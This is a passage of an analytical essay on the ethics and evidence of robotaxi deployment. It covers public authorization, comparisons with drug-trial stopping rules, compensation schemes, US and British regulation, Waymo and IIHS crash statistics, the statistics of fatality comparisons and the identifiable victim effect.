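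The complaint that the state decides for San Francisco is weaker than the one about companies. San Franciscans help elect the governor, who appoints the commissioners, and a city that keeps robotaxis out also denies them to visitors and commuters. But the commissioners decide for the whole state, while most of the risk and nuisance of an early fleet falls on one city.

### What drug trials require

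*Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, by a computer scientist and a management consultant, reverses Slotkin's comparison with a drug trial stopped early for benefit. One of the two, quoted by Schneier on Security, thought that a drug trial with as many deaths and injuries as the tests of self-driving cars "would surely have been halted", but conceded that there is no strict legal parallel.

An ethics committee must approve a drug trial before it begins. The researchers must explain the risks to each participant and get their consent, and participants can leave at any time. In large trials where patients may die, the company usually hands the incoming results to a monitoring committee of outside experts, and does not see how the two groups compare until the trial ends.

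The committee follows stopping rules that the researchers wrote in advance. The rules have to be strict because the more often a committee checks the results, the more likely it is to mistake luck for a real effect. If it applied the usual 5 percent test after each fifth of the data came in, a drug with no effect would have about a 14 percent chance of seeming to help or harm. Under one common rule, a committee that checks once, halfway through, recommends stopping for benefit only if luck alone would produce a difference that large in no more than about one in 200 trials. Committees often require less evidence to stop for harm.

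In 1989 a committee stopped part of an American trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats in people who had survived heart attacks. Of the 730 patients taking either of two drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. Doctors had been prescribing the drugs because they suppressed the irregular beats, and it seemed obvious that this would save lives. The researchers had expected deaths in both groups, and the committee stopped that part of the trial because of the difference between them.

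The Green Book author is therefore wrong to suggest that a certain number of deaths would be enough. A blog reader posting as Gorgasal made this point in reply and added that deaths during trials are "baked into the regulations". But Gorgasal overstated it by writing that, roughly speaking, trials stop as soon as more people die on the treatment than without it. No sensible committee would stop a large trial because 11 patients had died on the treatment and 10 without it.

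The comparison works better for trials in healthy people. In 2006 six young men in London suffered organ failure soon after their first dose of an experimental antibody, and the researchers stopped the trial at once. They didn't need a control group, because healthy young men hardly ever have organ failure. Similarly, a single crash of a kind that human drivers almost never have can be strong evidence of a fault in a self-driving car, even if its overall record is good.

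Stopping a trial early does less than Slotkin suggests. The researchers usually offer the drug to the patients on the placebo, and the company can apply to sell it. A regulator then decides, and patients can still refuse the drug if it is approved. Waymo's results also differ from a trial's because the company chose its own streets instead of having them assigned at random, and no outside committee held the data and applied a stopping rule Waymo had published beforehand. So the comparison supports quick action by whoever has the authority to act, but it doesn't give Waymo that authority.

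A better comparison for pedestrians is research on patients who cannot consent, such as people unconscious after a cardiac arrest. American regulators have allowed some such trials since 1996. Researchers must consult the local community and publicize their plans beforehand, have an independent committee monitor the trial, and publish the results afterward. In the early 2000s, people living where ambulances were testing a blood substitute could wear a blue bracelet to refuse it, but pedestrians have no similar way to opt out.

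These rules also require that each patient have a prospect of direct benefit from taking part. A city that applied the same test to everyone robotaxis put at risk could allow case A, where each resident's danger falls, but would have to refuse case B, because the walkers would be in more danger and get no benefit.

### Human drivers don't ask either

People who defend the net-benefit argument reply that pedestrians never consented to the risk from human drivers either, and have more reason to refuse a drunk driver than a careful robotaxi. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people may expose each other to risks that are roughly equal and mutual, as two drivers do. But this hardly justifies the risk that a driver imposes on a pedestrian who never drives.

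This reply works against people who object to robotaxis only because pedestrians have not consented, but it is weaker against those who want a public decision. Legislatures have authorized human driving, and they license drivers, require insurance and punish recklessness. Some have done the same for robotaxis, and others could.

Refusing permission also harms people who never agreed to that decision. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, considered the safety claims for robotaxis premature. Even if those claims are right, the company still needs the city's permission, though the city would have a strong reason to grant it. Similarly, a residents' group that proved a lower speed limit would save 40 lives a year would still have no authority to change the limit itself.

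The city can avoid most of the harm from a slow review by letting a small fleet operate while it decides about a larger one. Officials are harder to defend when they put off a decision for years because no law sets a deadline.

### Ways to make deployment legitimate

Washington, D.C., shows what public authorization can involve. In July 2026, more than 80 people and organizations testified at the council's ten-hour hearing on a robotaxi bill, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). The bill's November version would limit each robotaxi operator to 200 vehicles and let the city set how many cars one remote operator may oversee. It would also give rideshare drivers the right to organize, a provision unrelated to the cars' safety.

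Hearings favor people who know they have something at stake. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) reported that unions worried about drivers' jobs were defeating bills in many states, while Uber was lobbying for laws that would require networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers. The people robotaxis would save or kill can't know this in advance, so they can't send anyone to speak for them.

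Governing, a magazine for state and local officials, proposed a process for such disputes called decision-making under deep uncertainty. The parties test each policy against many possible futures, much as Kalra and Groves did with their 500 combinations, so they don't need to agree on a forecast first. This kind of work needs funding, and NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transport officials, noted that cities were generally pulling staff from other projects to deal with robotaxis because they had no operator fee to pay for new posts.

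With independent verification, officials would not have to take the company's word. Koopman and colleagues pointed out that aviation regulators get involved while engineers are still designing an aircraft, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Koopman suggested that independent bodies attest that a company follows the industry's safety standards. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act provides for government inspectors to investigate the causes of crashes.

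Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that because Waymo controlled what it shared, he couldn't judge whether its cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo replied that it publishes data on its crashes and their locations, and that the German firm TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance. This is more than its rivals have offered, but an audit of remote assistance doesn't show how safely the cars drive.

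Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, asked companies to state their release criteria in advance, as researchers do in a trial, and then report their progress against them. Vital City's *On what conditions should New York welcome robotaxis?* proposes that companies report their crashes and miles from every state and country where they operate, and give regulators video of serious crashes. Federal rules already require crash reports but let companies black out important details. The essay also proposes that states license the companies as drivers, fine them for breaking traffic laws and order them off the roads if they create an unreasonable risk.

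Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, wanted a public "safety contract" setting out in plain language what a car will do when a police officer waves traffic through a red light, when it meets a school bus, or when its lane is blocked. Crash reports don't give people this information. Regulators would also know exactly what a remote helper may tell a stuck car to do, and how quickly they could withdraw that power.

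Staged release limits the harm if the company's estimate is wrong. If each of the 200 cars in the D.C. proposal drove 150 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 11 million miles a year. At the national average rate, human drivers covering that distance each year would kill about one person in seven years. Even a fleet ten times as deadly would kill only one or two people a year until the city stopped it. But the fleet would also drive too few miles to prove that it prevents deaths, so officials would have to use injuries, near misses and tests to decide on the next stage.

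Software updates make this harder. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a new version may be much better or worse than the old one. If companies did this strictly and updated often, each version might be replaced before it had covered enough miles to move to the next stage. A regulator could instead have companies release each major update to a small part of the fleet first.

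A city also needs to be able to stop the cars once people depend on them. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) warned that a single company could come to dominate transportation, and proposed letting competitors enter the market freely and banning contracts that lock people in. They were worried about abuse of monopoly power, but competition would also help with safety, because officials will find it easier to order a dangerous fleet off the road if riders can use another one.

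### Paying victims without proving fault

Changing Lanes' *‘As Good as Ridehail’ Isn’t Good Enough (But It's Close)* endorsed "Operators Always Pay", a principle from an international association of transport regulators that would make robotaxi companies fully liable. A no-fault scheme goes further in one respect, because victims do not have to prove wrongdoing. The best-known precedent is compensation for vaccine injuries, since vaccines also prevent far more deaths than they cause but occasionally injure someone who would otherwise have been healthy.

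In the early 1980s, American parents filed many lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine, and several manufacturers left the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a national compensation program. Someone who believes that a covered vaccine injured her files a claim against the government rather than the manufacturer. If her injury is on an official list and began within the listed time after the shot, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. For other injuries, she has to prove that the vaccine was the cause. She never has to prove that anyone was at fault. The awards are funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine protects against.

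Manufacturers got protection in return. People have to go through the program before they can sue, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they can't sue a manufacturer for failing to design a safer vaccine. Compensation has not always been generous. The 1986 law set the payment for a death at $250,000 and did not link it to inflation. Claims about Covid vaccines went to a separate program, which had a one-year filing deadline and paid very few people in its first years.

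Robotaxis could support a much larger payment. In case B, suppose each of the 800,000 riders travels 10,000 miles a year, and a fund pays $5 million to the family of each of the 30 walkers killed. That comes to $150 million a year, or just under 2 cents a mile. For comparison, the D.C. bill, as Axios described it in July, would have taxed operators 15 cents a mile to discourage empty cars from circling.

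Such a fund would also spare families from proving what would have happened with a human driver. They would only have to show that a robotaxi caused the crash.

But the walkers in case B bear the danger without getting the protection that a vaccinated child gets. A flat levy would also charge a careful company as much as a careless one. If lawmakers also copied the protection from lawsuits over design, a company would have little financial reason to fix a fault that kept killing people. A levy that rose with each company's own crashes would avoid this. Congress gave up some of the financial pressure on vaccine makers because it feared shortages, but people in a city short of robotaxis still have other ways to get around.

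Britain has a scheme better suited to robotaxis. Under a 2018 law, when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, who doesn't have to prove a fault in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Compensation can't bring back the person who was killed, and paying for a death doesn't make it permissible to cause one. If it did, a rich company could endanger anyone it chose. A compensation fund is better seen as one condition a public authority can set for deployment, so that the company pays some of the cost when its estimate is wrong.

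### Who can permit or stop robotaxis in late 2026

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally set safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers and cities manage the streets. A company whose car meets the federal standards certifies this itself and does not need federal approval before selling or using it. A car without a steering wheel or pedals generally needs an exemption. Amazon's Zoox got one in the summer of 2026, and by September the federal road safety agency was investigating Tesla for deploying Cybercabs in Austin without going through the exemption process, according to Bode, a writer for the website Techdirt. The agency can also order recalls and was working on the first federal performance standards for self-driving vehicles.

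State governments mostly decide whether robotaxis may carry passengers. Texas has barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017. After robotaxis obstructed emergency crews, Texas introduced state licensing and required companies to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Bills on self-driving cars failed in at least seven other states, including Illinois and Virginia. Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans were trying to write local rules for cars that companies were already testing there.

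New York has been more resistant. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed pilot programs outside New York City that would have needed local communities' approval, but she withdrew the plan in February. On March 31 the city declined to renew Waymo's permit to test eight cars, Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported.

Congress could take much of this power away from states and cities. The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal law devoted to autonomous vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that the bill would override state laws on autonomous vehicles. A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, one of the bill's two original sponsors, withdrew her support and voted no but expected an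 eventual agreement, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supported the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that some proposals before Congress would eliminate state and local laws that protect road users. A single national standard makes sense for the design of a car that crosses state lines, but it is less obvious why Congress should decide local questions, such as how many robotaxis may wait outside a school in Minneapolis.

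A separate transportation bill would require manufacturers of self-driving trucks to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May, but it was still not law in mid-November. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and campaigners were asking them to abandon the bill. The party's likely committee chair refused to start over (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

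Britain makes more of the decision before deployment. A minister has to authorize a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and can suspend or withdraw the authorization later. A company that wants to run a driverless taxi service also needs a permit, which the government can't grant without the consent of the local taxi licensing authority.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who says that the car is safe enough? | Its maker, unless it needs an exemption | A government minister |
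| Who lets it carry passengers without a driver? | Usually the state | The national government, with local consent |
| Can a city refuse? | It depends on the state | Yes, if it licenses taxis |
| Who can stop it? | Federal regulators through recalls, and states that issue permits | The national government |

Transport for London, which answers to the elected mayor, is the city's licensing authority, so it has the kind of veto over driverless taxis that San Francisco lacked in 2023.

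## Whether the figures show that lives are saved

Unlike everyone in the invented city, officials in a real city don't know the death tolls in advance. By late 2026 they had good evidence that one company's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, much weaker evidence about deaths, and very little evidence about other companies.

### Waymo's count of injury crashes

In September 2026 Waymo updated its public figures to cover the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By its calculation, average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 1,024 crashes in which someone was hurt. Waymo's cars had about 183, or 82 percent fewer. It estimated that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone,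 while its own cars had 3.

Waymo's rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 93 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes that injured cyclists was 86 percent lower. Its injury record therefore looks more like case A than case B, where pedestrians are worse off.

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the federal road safety agency requires. To get a human crash rate for comparison, the company's researchers count crashes in police records from the same counties and divide by the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways and large vehicles. Because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, they divide the recorded number by 0.68. They also give more weight to busy districts, where robotaxis spend much of their time and human drivers crash more often.

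Adjusting for unreported crashes raises the estimated crash rate for human drivers, but it explains little of the difference between them and Waymo. Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers with the adjustment, and would have 74 percent fewer without it. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that set off an airbag, and its cars have 82 percent fewer of those too.

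### The insurance institute's study

To account for unreported human crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, removed minor crashes from the robotaxi total in *Rise of the machines*, rather than adding missing crashes to the human total. To decide which to remove, they read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, assuming so if an airbag went off but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene.

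Of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, 159 were kept for analysis, and 64 of these involved Waymos with no human driver. Those 64 crashes came to 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 60 and 75 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

| | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
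|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Austin is the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers, but that result means almost nothing because it rests on two crashes, neither of which injured anybody. Human drivers would have had 1.93 crashes over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's crash rate would have been 48 percent lower than that of human drivers instead of 3 percent higher. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

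The two sources disagree widely about human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that they have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of the area where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27, counting only police-reported crashes over a wider region that includes Oakland. The choice of neighborhoods therefore matters a great deal. But Waymo's own injury rate in the Bay Area, 0.67, is 47 percent lower than even the lower human figure.

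Waymo's advantage in injuries comes partly from having fewer people on board. Its cars were empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 25 of those 31 damaged only property. Of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo had passengers, 18 damaged only property. If all 64 crashes had involved passengers and caused injuries at the same rate as those 33, the 81 percent reduction would have been roughly 74 percent. Empty cars still spare people from injury, so this is a real benefit, although they also add traffic.

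The study is not fully independent of Waymo. Teoh and colleagues relied on the company's own mileage figures and on partly redacted crash reports, and two of them had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. They had to use Waymo's figures because no other company publishes enough mileage data. They counted 41 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars, for example, but lacked the mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

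Waymo's results are weak evidence about its competitors, because a company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepted that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but thought the federal data were too poor to monitor a large expansion.

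### Why deaths are harder to compare

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go to prove that they were no deadlier than people. American drivers had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile, F, was 0.0000000109. A car exactly that deadly has a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ of getting through n miles without killing anyone. To be 95 percent confident that a car with no deaths is no worse than human drivers, one needs n to be large enough that a car as deadly as they are would have only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

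(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would kill three people on average over about 275 million miles, with a 1 in 20 chance of killing nobody. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Injuries are easier to compare than deaths because they are far more common. Police recorded 77 injuries for every 100 million miles, about 70 times the number of deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is 20 percent better would take about 161 million miles for injuries and 11 billion for deaths. Waymo has driven more than 161 million miles but is nowhere near 11 billion.

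The 275 million miles also have to be free of deaths. Each death adds to the distance a company needs:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is no deadlier than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticized Kalra and Paddock's larger estimates because they use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For a car that is 90 percent less deadly than human drivers, their formula gives a required test distance of about 70 million miles. Human drivers would kill fewer than one person on average over that distance, so even a perfect record would not show that the car is safer. Kalra and Paddock had said that the approximation suits samples with more than 30 failures. An exact calculation gives the same car a 74 percent chance of driving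 275 million miles without a death.

### What Waymo's record of deaths allows

Waymo's cars have driven nearly 275 million miles and have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, called it the first fatal crash in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another driver then struck and killed the motorcyclist, according to Boing Boing (2025).

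A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, wrote that the robotaxi was not to blame. Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, also counted three fatal crashes involving Waymos through that month and said nobody had proved what caused them.

Anyone who leaves out crashes that Waymo didn't cause, and so says that its cars have killed nobody, must also leave blameless human drivers out of the comparison. The speeding driver in San Francisco hit six vehicles, so seven drivers or robots were involved in a fatal crash, though only one of them seems to have caused it. The human crash rates that Waymo and the institute use would count all seven.

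Fatal crashes can be roughly compared on that basis. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars drove, and Waymo's cars were involved in two. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human drivers', its cars would be involved in two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 96 percent lower to 21 percent higher than the human drivers' rate.

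Comparing only the crashes each side caused gives a similar result. If human drivers were mainly to blame in half of their six crashes, they caused three and Waymo caused none, a difference that chance alone would produce about 5 percent of the time. The figure of six may also be too high, because Waymo seems to do more of its driving on slow streets. In the institute's study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes.

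Waymo's cars have probably prevented some deaths, but perhaps only a handful, and the data on deaths alone do not prove it. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it publishes no separate figure for them.

The injury figures strengthen the case. It would be surprising if cars that cause 95 percent fewer serious injuries caused as many deaths as human drivers, since speeding and drunk driving lead to both. It is possible, though, because a car could avoid nearly all the usual crashes but have an unusual fault that killed many people at once. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' warnings that catastrophic crashes are rare and that Waymo's cars stick to urban roads it has already mapped.

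Waymo has also tried to estimate deaths by simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is not very surprising, because software that stops at red lights won't cause a crash by running one. The larger weakness is that the simulation covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out the new victims Patrick Lin worried about, who would have been unharmed with human drivers.

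### Which human drivers to compare with

Reporting on the institute's study, Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low" because average drivers include people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agreed that crashing less often than average drivers doesn't by itself make a car safe. They wrote that it is reasonable to compare robotaxis both with how people actually drive and with how well a person could drive, but that the two comparisons answer different questions.

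*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a conference paper by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes Goodall's attempt to calculate the crash rate of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Goodall used studies that record people's everyday driving to estimate how much each bad habit raises the odds of a crash, then adjusted the average crash rate accordingly. A better estimate is hard to make because police record how many drunk drivers crash, but nobody records how many miles drunk people drive.

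Waymo's cars would probably still have fewer injury crashes if they were compared with careful drivers instead of average ones. They have 18 percent as many as the average driver, so a careful driver would have to be more than five times safer than average to match them. The choice of comparison matters more for deaths. Alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes in the figures Kalra and Paddock used. If removing all of those crashes cut the 2024 death rate from 1.20 to about 0.71 per 100 million miles, a company would need about 423 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier than sober drivers.

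Strictly speaking, testing the net-benefit argument means comparing a robotaxi with whoever would have driven in its place, not with the average driver or the model driver. The safety gain is far larger than the average suggests for someone who would have driven home drunk from a bar, and smaller for someone who would have called an Uber, if Uber's drivers are more careful than most. Waymo would like to compare its cars with taxis and ride-hailing but says no public data would allow it. The model driver is more relevant to negligence.

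The newness of Waymo's cars explains only a little of their safety advantage. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for all human-driven cars and for those from model years 2018 to 2021. Injury claims were 92 percent less frequent than for all cars and 90 percent less frequent than for the newer ones. If good brakes had been making up for poor software, as in Koopman and Widen's example of a risk subsidy, the gap should have been much smaller in the comparison with the newer cars.

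Road type and time of day are harder to allow for. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too little on freeways. None of its five areas gets much snow. The comparison adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day, which may make Waymo look worse than it should, since driving late at night is more dangerous. In the institute's study, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes.

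The comparison leaves out some harm. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, Waymo excludes the crash, because police records don't count vehicles that made no contact. A patient who dies because a stalled robotaxi blocked an ambulance wouldn't appear either. Human drivers also cause deaths in these ways, and nobody seems to know whether they or robotaxis cause more.

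### Software updates and faults in a whole fleet

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the car stays the same for the full 275 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, a rate Waymo reported when it had driven about 170 million miles, a single version would need 16 months to cover that distance. Waymo says that splitting its record by version would leave too few crashes to analyze, and that its latest miles make up most of the total. That is a fair reason for pooling the miles, but it doesn't resolve Koopman's worry about updates.

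A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defended calculations that assume nothing changes, because they show how inadequate the evidence is even in the best conditions. He and his colleagues preferred to ask how much driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have from their tests. If the tests make it 80 percent likely that a car is 90 percent less deadly than human drivers, and 20 percent likely that it is just as deadly, then 100 million miles without a death raise the first probability to 91 percent. A company can reach a useful conclusion this way in far fewer than 275 million miles, but only if the tests deserved that much confidence.

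Faults that affect every car at once are a more serious problem for the statistics. The usual margins of error assume that crashes are independent, which is mostly true when millions of different people drive. For example, a robotaxi fleet might normally save 10 lives a year but have a 1 in 20 chance each year of a faulty update or cyberattack that kills 300 people. On average, the fleet would cause five more deaths a year than it prevents. Yet it would have a 77 percent chance of going five years without such a disaster, and its record during that time would look excellent.

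Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars carry a risk like that, but its crash record can't rule one out. In Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association said people should judge the technology by data over millions of miles, not by a single viral video. That is the right way to estimate the average crash rate, but a single crash can reveal a fault that every car shares.

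In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote that no systematic program of outside testing yet existed and proposed one with two parts. The first, much like a driver's license exam, tests how the car handles known situations, such as another driver cutting in. The second puts the car in simulated traffic where dangerous moments are far more common than on real roads. If simulated drivers cut in 1,000 times as often as real ones, the researchers give each resulting crash one thousandth of the weight to estimate the ordinary crash rate without simulating billions of uneventful miles. The estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are, and the tests could still miss a fault that nobody thought to simulate.

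### Tesla's figures for driver assistance

Tesla's claims for Autopilot are much weaker than Waymo's, mainly because a human is supposed to be watching. If the software steers toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel in time, Tesla records safe miles. Its figures measure how well a person and the software drive together, not how well the software would drive alone. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off when the road gets difficult, so the more dangerous miles count as human driving.

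The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that driver assistance systems bring risks of their own, because supervising them is monotonous and many drivers trust them too much. So a low crash rate for either driver assistance or robotaxis doesn't show that the other is safe.

Tesla also counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, whereas the national figure it uses for comparison, one crash per 652,000 miles, covers any crash the police recorded. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about four police-recorded crashes per million miles but only about one that sets off an airbag in their own car. Comparing airbag crashes with police-recorded crashes could therefore make a car look almost four times safer than it is.

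Another mismatch makes Tesla look worse. The national figure counts a collision between two cars as one crash, while Tesla would count it once for each Tesla involved. Since the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, the average American car is in a crash about every 360,000 miles, not every 652,000. Together, the two mismatches would still overstate Tesla's advantage by a factor of about two, before any correction for highways, where people mostly used Autopilot.

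Tesla's 2018 claim about deaths covered every car that had the Autopilot hardware, whether or not the driver had switched it on, so it didn't measure Autopilot in use. These figures don't support Tesla's estimate of 900,000 lives saved a year, though they don't prove that driver assistance increases deaths.

### Other ways to prevent road deaths

Even a perfect comparison with human drivers leaves out everything else a city could do about road deaths. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, accused promoters of self-driving cars of presenting them as the only solution, though they didn't deny that the cars might be safe. They objected that companies kept citing the world's 1.25 million annual road deaths as if the cars could prevent them all, although many people die on roads with no lane markings and permanent construction, where the software would struggle. They quoted the chairman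 of India's largest carmaker, who thought no such technology would work where nobody follows the rules.

American road deaths peaked in 1972 and fell for decades afterward without self-driving cars. Bailey and Erickson credit seat belts, airbags, better road design and campaigns against drunk driving. They favor the Safe System approach, in which engineers accept that drivers will make mistakes and design roads so that those mistakes don't kill people. Roundabouts, for example, slow cars down and change the angle of collisions so that injuries are milder. Barriers keep cars from crossing into oncoming traffic, and better public transport reduces the need to drive.

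Some of their evidence has the same weakness as the evidence on robotaxi deaths. They report that fatal crashes fell by 100 percent at Maryland intersections that got roundabouts, but most intersections go years without a death whatever their design. Their broader comparison of 53 countries found that those that adopted the Safe System approach had the lowest death rates and the fastest declines, though these countries may also be richer or stricter about drunk driving. In Minnesota, one of three American states that adopted the approach early, road deaths fell by 40 percent in ten years.

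Waymo replies that nobody has to choose between its cars and safer streets. Private investors pay for the cars, so they take no money from roundabouts, and safer streets also protect Waymo's passengers. It also argues that few alternatives do as much. Automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only a quarter of all crashes, so it prevents about one in eight crashes overall.

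The reply is convincing about money but less so about attention, because the same few officials have to both deal with robotaxis and redesign the streets. If robotaxis can't drive in the countries where most road deaths happen, they won't help there either. That is a good reason to build safer roads in India, but it doesn't justify keeping robotaxis out of Phoenix.

The two solutions could conflict over public transport in particular, if robotaxis draw people off buses as Koopman feared. Waymo says its cars would have to increase total driving by over 80 percent before they caused a net rise in crashes. This understates its case for trips that replace human driving, since at 18 percent of the human crash rate a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before crashes rose. The figure offers no reassurance about trips that replace bus rides.

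The number of lives robotaxis save also depends on what a city has already done to reduce road deaths. In case A they save 40 a year. If the city first halves its deaths by lowering speed limits, and robotaxis still cut the remainder by 40 percent, they save 20. Doing both leaves 30 deaths a year, fewer than either policy would alone.

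## Whether people value identified lives above statistical ones

Defenders of the net-benefit argument often attribute opposition to a bias toward identified lives over statistical ones, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Psychologists have tested this effect mainly by asking people for donations, and the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests.

The usual example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987. Strangers sent her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, wrote that the same money could have saved hundreds of lives if spent on preventive health care for children. But this one case proves little, because many sick children are also identified and receive no donations.

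### Four possible explanations

Jenni and Loewenstein tried to separate several differences between an identified victim, such as a child trapped in a well, and a statistical one. People know more about the child. Her accident has already happened, and she will certainly die without help, whereas a statistical death is only probable. She is also the only person in danger, so rescuers can save everyone at risk, while a safety program usually saves a small share of a large group.

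They wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in only one of these respects and showed them to 127 people, mostly students. One pair concerned road safety. A program could save either 25 of the 50,000 people said to die on American roads each year, or all 25 who die at a particular highway interchange. Of the 127 people, 86 rated each scenario separately for importance, with these results:

| What differed between the scenarios | Rated the case closer to an identified victim higher | Rated the other case higher | Rated them equally |
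|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details about the victim | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certain deaths instead of probable ones | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Harm already done instead of still ahead | 12 | 24 | 50 |
| Saving 25 of 25 instead of 25 of 50,000 | 44 | 13 | 29 |

Describing an injured driver as a young secretary on her way to see her parents made no difference. The remaining 41 people compared the scenarios side by side and showed no clear preference for preventing deaths that were certain to happen. They still preferred saving 25 people out of 25, by 21 to 3, with 17 indifferent.

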